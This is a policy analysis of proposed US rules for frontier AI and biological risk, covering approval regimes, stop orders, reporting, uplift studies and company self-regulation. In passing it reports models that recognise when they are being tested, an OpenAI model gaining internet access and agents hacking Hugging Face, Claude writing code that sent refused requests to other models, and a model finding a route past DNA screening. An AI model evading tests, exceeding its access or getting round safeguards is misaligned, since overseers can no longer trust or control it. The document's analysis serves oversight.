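Some proposals that appear to require approval would only require developers to take part in testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit information to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and bar them from deploying a model until they complied with the programme's requirements, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). On that description, a developer that cooperated fully might still be free to release a model with alarming test results.

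The bill would nevertheless give officials much more information than a company's own report. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The ban on deployment without compliance would also cover open-weight release, so the government could at least examine an open-weight model while a single company still controlled it.

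The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* has a similar gap. Its main recommendations would require biological testing before deployment but would not make release depend on the result. The rewards it proposes for good practice include preference in government purchasing and priority access to federal testing facilities. These would matter less to a developer that planned to give its model away than to a company that wanted government contracts.

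This proposal suits biology better than most because it covers automated laboratories as well as AI models. It would apply to systems that, alone or in combination, exceed set levels of computing and biological capability. That could include a modest chatbot connected to a laboratory that carries out its instructions, even if neither was alarming alone. Congress would have to specify whether a system must exceed both levels, because if so, a biological design model that used little computing would not be covered.

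The Belfer Center's other paper, *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, proposes a system of licensed private auditors. The government would define the safety outcomes, and the auditors would enforce them using technical standards from CAISI or its parent institute. For example, officials might require that a chatbot give novices no significant help with a list of dangerous tasks, and let the auditors decide how to test this. Auditors could then change an outdated test without waiting for a new regulation.

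This proposal is closer to requiring approval because the auditors would enforce safeguards, and the paper lists review before deployment among the things the country lacks. The FRONTIER Act would also license private assessors, but a model could remain available while they assessed it. The paper's main recommendations do not specify whether an auditor's refusal would block a release or whether a government official would have to confirm it. In either case, a developer would probably want a right of appeal, since a private company would be deciding whether another company could sell its product.

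### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which takes a position between requiring approval and granting only an emergency power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

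Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, with outsiders checking the work. This overlaps with the argument for approval, because developers would have to produce evidence early. But the power to stop a model would still depend on the model posing a danger, so the bill, as its sponsors describe it, is closer to the FRONTIER Act. A developer with an incomplete safety case might face a fine but not have to wait for permission to release its model.

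The SAFE AI Act differs most clearly from the FRONTIER Act in its treatment of state law. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in June that the discussion draft preceding the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from requiring tests before release. Under the SAFE AI Act, a state that considered federal law too weak could presumably adopt its own approval rule. If a large state did so, developers might delay a release everywhere to avoid maintaining different versions.

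The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text in November, while Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act.

### Too few assessors

An approval system needs enough qualified people to review every covered model. If ten developers each submitted a major model every two months and each review took three months, about fifteen reviews would be under way at any time. Each would need some of the few specialists who understand both AI and biology.

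A shortage of staff would cause different problems under the two kinds of law. With an emergency power, dangerous models might stay on the market because nobody had examined them. With an approval rule, safe models would wait in a queue, and the regulator would be pressed to approve models after a superficial review. Such a review could be worse than none if the public and the developer took approval as proof of safety.

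Methods may be as scarce as people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for federal AI rules because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The institute says the blueprint's steps have prerequisites that it does not state. The same objection applies to approval, since an assessor cannot fairly reject a model for failing a standard that nobody has written.

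Supporters can reply that the government should write the standards first. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of AI hazards, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens, with stronger safeguards at each level. It would give several agencies six months to publish the scale. That deadline is tight, so a law would need an interim rule for models that were ready before the scale was published. Licensing private auditors could also add reviewers faster than government hiring, but this would work only if developers could not choose the most lenient auditor.

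### The cost of waiting

Every month of review also delays a model's potential benefits. A system that can reason about dangerous viruses may also help researchers develop vaccines against them. The Belfer Center warns that excessive regulation could slow American medicine and AI, while weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse, and it treats both as national security risks.

Proponents would limit the delay by reviewing fewer models. The Future of Life Institute would impose the strictest requirements only on the most advanced systems and allow some company-run assessments for less powerful ones. A regulator could also let named hospitals and laboratories use a model while it is under review, much as the government let approved organisations regain access to Mythos 5 before others.

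A deadline would help, but Congress would have to decide what happened when the regulator missed it. If the model could be released automatically, an understaffed regulator would in effect return the burden of proof to the government. If the model had to stay unreleased, the deadline would do little for the developer. A sensible compromise would allow automatic release for models that had passed a basic screen for biological capability, and require the regulator to explain in writing any further delay to the rest.

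### Tests that the developer helps to shape

An assessor depends on the developer even when the developer does not pay it. The developer usually knows best how to get strong performance from its model, and it prepares the version for testing. If it supplied a chatbot without internet search or protein-design tools and added them after approval, the assessor would have tested a less capable system than the public received. A developer might do this without intending to deceive, because the tools were not ready.

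The Future of Life Institute conceded in 2024 that the field had no established benchmark for hazardous behaviour and that assessors would need extensive testing across several measures. Supporters of required approval see this as a reason for caution, while critics can reply that an immature test makes refusing a model as arbitrary as approving it. Both are right that testing is immature, so an approval rule would have to accept several kinds of evidence instead of a single score.

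Better access would reduce the developer's influence. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials examine the parameters and training data, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing federal examiners inside the companies with full access to models and facilities. The Pentagon already puts staff in its contractors' factories to oversee work. Examiners who watched a model being built could notice that a test omitted an important tool. But they might become too friendly with the people they supervised, so the government would need to rotate them.

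Approval would have to cover a specific version of the model with specific tools and safeguards. Otherwise a developer could pass the review and then change any of these. Requiring a new review for every small update would overwhelm the assessors, so the law would need to define which changes are substantial enough to require one, such as new biological training data or a connection to an automated laboratory.

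### Danger before release

A rule that applied only at release would let a developer use a dangerous model internally, possibly for months. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model during an internal test. Waiting for approval could increase the risk, because staff would use the finished model for longer before release and intruders would have more time to steal it.

Many supporters of mandatory testing therefore want it to begin earlier. In September, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen and Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders through Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). It called for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally", under standards the government would set. The AI Threat Prevention Act would require testing before systems are "used or deployed", which could also cover use by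 a developer's own staff.

Congress could require approval in stages, because no one can fully test a model before running it. The developer would first show that it could contain the model and protect its parameters, then test the model in isolation, and only then seek permission for general staff use or public release. Each stage would add delay, but an outside assessor would see a worrying biological result while only a small testing team had access to the model.

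## The case against new mandatory powers

The main opponents of new federal powers over AI models are President Trump, his AI adviser David Sacks and the Republicans in Congress who think the companies should mostly police themselves. Apart from free-speech objections, which mainly concern stop orders, they and others raise five practical objections. Some weigh more heavily against one power than the other. For example, if officials lack expertise, that is a reason to distrust their stop orders but also to let them ask for reports.

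### What officials know

In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring AI companies to have a kill switch. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls it the AI Emergency Button Act and says that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that he called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor. Paul wanted senators to hear from people in the industry before debating how to regulate it.

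That objection concerns skipping the debate, so it would not apply to a bill that had gone through committee. The June order to Anthropic gives opponents a better reason to doubt officials' judgement. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, describes officials passing on their concerns through informal channels and reportedly giving Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. SecureBio expects improvisation to be more dangerous in biology than in hacking, because a model's biological capabilities are harder to observe and measure.

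In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) describes how officials can make such decisions well. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the President immediately. Panjabi recalls advising him to wait. His team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

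The team needed a trigger and the data to tell whether it had been met. An AI regulator could set the trigger itself, but most of the data would have to come from developers. Officials' ignorance is therefore a good reason to avoid a hasty stop order, but a weak reason to oppose mandatory reporting, which would give them that data.

### Who gains from the rules

Sacks objects that regulation would serve the companies asking for it. He called Dario Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry steers regulation to its own advantage (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). The charge is somewhat more plausible because so many large developers now want rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same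 day. In September, Sacks had already portrayed the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies. He suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had drawn new attention to AI reform (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

The economic argument is that compliance burdens small companies more than large ones, whatever anyone's motives, because many of the costs are roughly the same for both. If audits, lawyers and biological testing cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%.

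The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because its audits apply only to companies with very large AI budgets, and its duties for start-ups cost much less. The argument would be stronger against an approval rule that covered small developers, especially if the rule extended to biological design models, whose makers may be university laboratories or young companies with no compliance staff.

A rule that profits Anthropic could still prevent an outbreak, so self-interest also doesn't show that a rule is bad. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares Sacks's worry about capture but draws a different conclusion, that AI needs regulation and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design it.

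Large companies can also gain influence when there is no law. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House and left with a new voluntary framework. The government kept its rulebook private, and smaller AI labs were unhappy about it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). If the rules were in a statute, those labs could at least read them and testify against them.

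### Foreign competition

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and has vowed not to "stifle" the technology. The concern is that every delay at home gives foreign developers time to catch up, and may push users towards foreign open-weight models that no American order can recall. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a related argument about her own field in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She opposed slowing research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Applied to biology, the argument would be that Americans need the best models to prepare defences against whatever others build.

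A delay helps competitors more if it holds up work on the next model than if it holds up only a release. A developer that finishes a new model every six months could build the next one during a three-month pre-release review, so the public would get each model three months late, but the delay would not grow. Amodei's proposed wait would instead delay work on the next model. If every generation triggered a three-month wait, the developer's cycle would lengthen from six months to nine, and it would produce four generations in three years instead of six.

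The objection is therefore serious against Amodei's plan, moderate against an approval rule, and weak against an emergency power that would rarely be used. It hardly applies to reporting, because reporting delays nothing. A technical lead also would not protect Americans from a pathogen that someone made with the help of an American model.

### Medical research

Restrictions on dangerous biology can also block useful biology. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) raises this concern about a report from the research organisation RAND that recommends protecting some of the biological tools and datasets behind recent medical advances. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, accepts that biological data is open for a good reason, "discovery and saving lives".

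Guerra's answer is tiered access, which lets only legitimate scientists, not the general public, use the data most open to misuse. A stop order could similarly limit a model to verified laboratories. This would preserve most of the medical benefit, though researchers at little-known institutions might wait longer for verification than those at famous universities.

Researchers already face restrictions that no government has ordered. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. But Anthropic does not make protein design and other research biology capabilities generally available in its most capable model.

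Anthropic has also banned users. Panjabi writes that the company disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models, including one involving a researcher who was studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Scientists also study this question to prepare for a pandemic, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the ban prevented a danger or interrupted legitimate work. A law could give such a researcher a right of appeal, whereas under a purely voluntary system the company decides whether to offer one.

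### A store of dangerous findings

Mandatory reporting could also put dangerous knowledge in one place. If every developer had to tell the same office which models could help with a weapon and how users had got around the safeguards, an intruder could learn a great deal from one break-in. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people.

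Legislators who favour reporting have accepted part of this objection. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Anthropic and OpenAI recently acted on the same concern when they restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography.

But a report can be useful without including dangerous instructions. A developer could report that half of novices completed a harmless substitute task with the model's help and a tenth did without it, and leave out the protocol and the conversations. Officials would learn that the model helped substantially, and the report would be of little use to a thief who wanted to exploit that help. A thief would still have more to gain from the developer's own servers, which hold the full conversations and the model itself.

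This objection is therefore mainly a reason to keep reports short and store them securely. It applies more to outside assessors with access to a developer's unredacted files, as under the FRONTIER Act, because a thief could also steal the files from any assessor that copied them.

### The White House accord

The administration prefers self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, speaking at the event, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of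 regulating them.

The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
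- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and receives their reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, who also signed, told reporters it was only "a start".

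The accord goes further than the state laws by calling for companies to watch for biological capability during training, before there is any incident to report. Its weakness is that none of the four layers includes the government. If an internal test showed that an unreleased chatbot could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the result would pass from the staff to the auditor and then to the board committee. If the board decided that the risk was acceptable, nobody outside the company would have the power under the accord to delay the release.

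Panjabi makes much the same criticism, objecting that the accord leaves companies largely responsible for deciding what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. He would prefer specific warning signs, each paired in advance with an action. One such sign is evidence that someone without advanced expertise had used AI to overcome experimental problems that once required an expert.

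### Safety frameworks and information sharing

Most of the largest developers had written their own safety frameworks before the accord, and some had promised to notify the government of dangerous capabilities. They can also withdraw a model quickly. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of company practices, OpenAI said it could roll back its models worldwide and had done so when an update made one of them too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it could do the same within 12 hours. It also reported a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about certain kinds of risk, such as biological risk.

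These answers weaken any claim that a stop order would be technically impractical. They are less reassuring about reporting, since the survey found no published framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents.

Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have signed an agreement to exchange information on three subjects: flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement covers biological weapons. The third subject would cover a test that revealed a dangerous capability but harmed no one, which none of the three state laws treats as an incident.

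Such an exchange could work faster than a government channel. If one company discovered a way around a biology filter, its competitors could test their own filters the same day. A company may also speak more freely to engineers with the same problem than to a regulator that might fine it. However, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the exchange is implemented and used, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share anything. It also found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies. The agreement does not assure the public that officials will hear of a danger, and a company that receives a warning can protect only its own models.

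### Liability and safe harbours

Lawsuits could give developers a reason to be careful without requiring them to get a regulator's approval. A company that might have to pay for the damage from an outbreak has an incentive to test its models, but testing also creates evidence that victims could use against it. A safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions, would reduce that risk.

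SecureBio proposes one for developers that submit their models to independent biological testing and address the risks it identifies. Testing would be compulsory only for models that the federal government buys or deploys. A 2026 Virginia law directed a state commission to study a related idea, in which developers would volunteer for checks by expert bodies and earn a seal of approval.

Safe-harbour protection is worth only as much as the liability it removes. A developer that saw a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion judgement would value protection at about $10 million, and would pay $2 million for testing to get it. But victims of an outbreak would struggle to prove which model, if any, had helped the attacker. A developer that thought no court would trace the harm to its chatbot would have little reason to take a test it might fail, even if the protection were free. A safe harbour would therefore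 work best alongside the strict liability that the Future of Life Institute supports.

It would also have to define what counts as addressing a risk. If any filter were enough, a company could release a model with a filter that users could easily bypass and still keep its protection, and the victims would lose their claim against the company.

SecureBio does not present these incentives as a full substitute for public powers. It writes that policymakers will still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next.

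### Screening DNA instead of models

Another alternative is to control the materials a person would need to act on a model's advice, rather than the model itself. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would require companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders and customers. It would place no duty on a developer whose chatbot could explain how to make a pathogen.

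This approach has a large advantage over a stop order because it works no matter which model the customer used, including an open-weight one. It also does not restrict the model's harmless uses. Panjabi would extend screening to remote-controlled laboratories and to machines that make DNA on a user's own bench. But in October he wrote that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January.

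Screening has its own limits. SecureBio lists evading DNA screening among the tasks at which frontier models are becoming more useful, so better models may weaken the control that was supposed to make regulating them unnecessary. A company that rejected a suspicious order might also not know that a model had designed it. Panjabi therefore supports watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems, which would mean regulating some models.

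RAND's report combines nine measures, including controls on information and materials and efforts to detect misuse, and does not present screening as a replacement for safeguards on models. Screening is also a mandate with compliance costs, so a lawmaker who supports it cannot reject rules for AI developers merely because they are compulsory.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Opponents of a stop order can point out that OpenAI has already paused its own work twice. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

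In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

The September pause is good evidence that a developer will sometimes make a real sacrifice without being forced to. It may also have come sooner than a government order could have. Limited internet access would probably not have met the FRONTIER Act's standard of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary of Commerce might have had no power to act.

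But the first pause came only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on 29 September, during the second pause, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

A biological danger would be harder for the company to notice. When a model reaches the internet, engineers can see that something has gone wrong, cut the connection and check that it stays cut. A model that gives dangerous advice on virology may be working as its users expect, so the company would learn of the danger only by looking for it. The September pause also affected training and evaluation, not a product that customers were paying for. Neither pause shows whether OpenAI would withdraw a popular model for months over an ambiguous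 biology test. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the company's leaders said in December that labs should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems, which suggests they do not think pauses are enough.

### The cryptography disclosures

Anthropic and OpenAI have also volunteered the kind of information that a reporting law would require. When their models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects data, the companies told the US government. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

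The companies responded on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. In it, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

This is the best example available to opponents of mandatory reporting. Two competitors took a sensitive capability finding to the government before anyone had used it to cause harm, and the three state laws would probably not have required an incident report. It is a weaker example for opponents of stop orders. The NSA's request left the decision with the companies, and the agency had no obvious way to insist if it was right about the danger. Goldwasser's argument implies that the companies' freedom to continue was valuable if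 the agency was wrong.

The companies also had less reason to stay silent than they would in biology. A chatbot's ability to help a novice make a pathogen is a flaw in the company's own product, which the company could lose by reporting it, while a weakness in a widely used code is a flaw in somebody else's system, and finding it is an impressive scientific result. In cryptography, the government has an agency full of specialists who can judge the finding, and engineers can replace a weak code once they know about it. A vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

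## Can biological danger be measured well enough to trigger a report or an order?

Existing tests can show that a model knows a great deal about dangerous biology, but they are much worse at measuring how much that knowledge would help someone who wanted to misuse it. Researchers have measured this help, known as uplift, directly only a few times, mostly with outdated models, and the results depend heavily on whether participants worked in a laboratory or at a computer.

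### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest laboratory study so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience got access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. A random half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Without being taught how, both groups had to complete five tasks that resemble the steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

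The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the models gave no visible advantage. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most notably in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

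These results are very uncertain because so few people finished. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With the low success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so the models might have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

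A result this uncertain would neither justify an emergency order nor satisfy a rule requiring approval before release.

Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would be hard for a real attacker. But they had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are more than a year old.

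### Novices at a computer

The results differ when the work is digital. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without models on three of the four sets the experts had attempted.

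The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. This suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could, and that uplift could grow as people learn to use them better, even if the models stay the same. About 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the questions online. A more important weakness is that nobody had to do anything by hand. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in their September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that uplift exists but is mainly in digital tasks. They warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. They also cite an analysis that disputes the importance of hands-on skill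 and reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known human virus. That is worrying, but the trial by Hong and colleagues shows that people can still fail with a capable model's help.

A third kind of study asks people to plan an attack without carrying it out. Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights did this with a model before its release (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Novices wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without the model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some of the model-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore give expert-level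 instructions without making a novice's biological plan measurably better than one based on public sources.

The three studies also define "novice" differently. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant subject for biological plans, and Zhang and colleagues relied on what participants said about their backgrounds. A law that required a report whenever a model substantially helped a novice would need to define the term, because a biology student may know enough to ask useful questions that a complete beginner would not. Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training may benefit more than novices for this reason.

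### Expert-level tests

Controlled studies with people take months, so evaluators usually test the model alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%, according to Chan and colleagues.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model beat every previously tested model on three of four knowledge tests. A variant that SecureBio calls "railfree" also set a record on a test involving the screening of DNA orders. It identified an approach that got past some screening systems but would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. A test that recorded only success or failure would have missed that inconvenience.

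Some tests now measure what AI models can do as well as what they know. Chan and colleagues describe ABC-Bench, in which every AI agent tested beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, evading screening and writing instructions for laboratory robots. In three follow-up experiments, a robot following a model's instructions assembled DNA with the expected sequences. This narrows the gap between digital and physical work, but an attacker would still need the robot, the materials and a way to recover from mistakes.

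An evaluator also has to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on. SecureBio combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, on which some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse risky questions. A low score could mean that a model has little knowledge or that it refuses to answer. The difference matters to a regulator because a user who bypassed the safeguards would have access to whatever knowledge the model has. SecureBio's separate BioTIER test checks whether models refuse dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and still answer harmless ones.

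Models can also behave differently when someone is testing them. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A dangerous model that did this could pass a biology test and stay below a legal threshold based on that test.

### What developers conclude about their own models

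Developers have to turn this evidence into a decision. Anthropic uses two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. In June 2026, it treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It also placed Opus 5, a less restricted model, at CB-1 (Anthropic).

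The company reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, explains that a model meets the threshold if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon. The review notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. These are probably more informative than written tests, but they are slow to repeat for each new model and hard for an outsider to check.

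Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a much weaker finding than detecting it, and a reporting law would need to specify which result should trigger a report. Using the weaker finding would produce earlier reports, but it could apply to nearly every leading model.

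A developer that acts on the weaker finding also blocks a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. This might have blocked a student's question about cell division, because the company could not reliably separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones.

Results from different companies are also hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no model report met a standard set of criteria for describing chemical and biological tests. Until developers test and report in the same way, a regulator could not tell whether one company's "high risk" was worse than another's "moderate risk".

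### Biological design models

Biological design models are even harder to evaluate. Researchers can test a chatbot by comparing people who have it with people who don't. The main question about a design model is whether its designs work, which researchers can confirm only by making them. Nobody should make a dangerous pathogen to find out whether a model can design one, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes or compare the model's predictions with existing data.

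The bacteriophage experiment is the best example of a harmless substitute. Chan and colleagues say the models Evo and Evo 2 produced genomes that yielded 16 viable phages, but they also cite a later study that found Evo 2's viable designs stayed close to known sequences. No published study has shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. The phages show that the general approach can work, but the experiment did not test the abilities to spread, cause disease and evade the immune system, which a virus that infects people would also need.

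Developers can also shape a model's abilities by choosing its training data, though others can undo this with further training. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. An assessment of the original release would not have measured this ability. The relevant test for an open-weight design model is therefore what it can do after modification.

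One analysis in the review counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The evidence is weakest for the kind of model that most of the proposed laws leave out.

### Five cases of misuse

Besides using tests to predict misuse, developers can look for it among their users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. In all five, people evaded the company's restrictions on where its models are available.

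| | Research | Claude's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | Altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, for a project at a military research institute | A filter blocked the original requests. Claude later edited research documents and wrote code that sent refused requests to other companies' models |
| **Case 2** | How bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease | The filters confined the researcher to two weaker models, which helped with planning, data analysis and editing |
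| **Case 3** | How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| **Case 4** | A collection of venom molecules, and software to optimise them for use in medicines | The filter allowed most of the work |
| **Case 5** | Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | The filter allowed most of the work. Claude also helped write progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague |

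Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform operator in the first case regained access within days. The company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because they could face harm if identified.

Whether these were incidents depends on the definition. All five breached a safeguard in the ordinary sense, because someone got around the location restriction. But the biological filter worked as intended in the second case, and in the last three it allowed research it was not designed to block. None of the five would clearly be a critical safety incident under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, since nobody stole a model or suffered a known injury, and the deception came from people, not the model. Representative Moran's bill comes closer because it covers help a model could give weapons makers. Anthropic could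 still reply that these were trained scientists who might have managed without the model's help.

An outsider can be confident that scientists connected to state institutions wanted to use American models for sensitive research and were willing to hide their locations to do so. Banning their accounts did not always keep them out. The cases also show that a developer can learn things about foreign research that governments may not know. Anthropic shared its findings on the first case with government authorities, who could compare them with other intelligence.

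It is much harder to tell whether Claude made anyone more dangerous. Anthropic thought its help in the bird flu case was mainly clerical. Writing a grant application in an hour saves time, but an experienced virologist could have written one without Claude. The cases are also among the most notable the company found, so they are weak evidence of how common such misuse is. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions of concern found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

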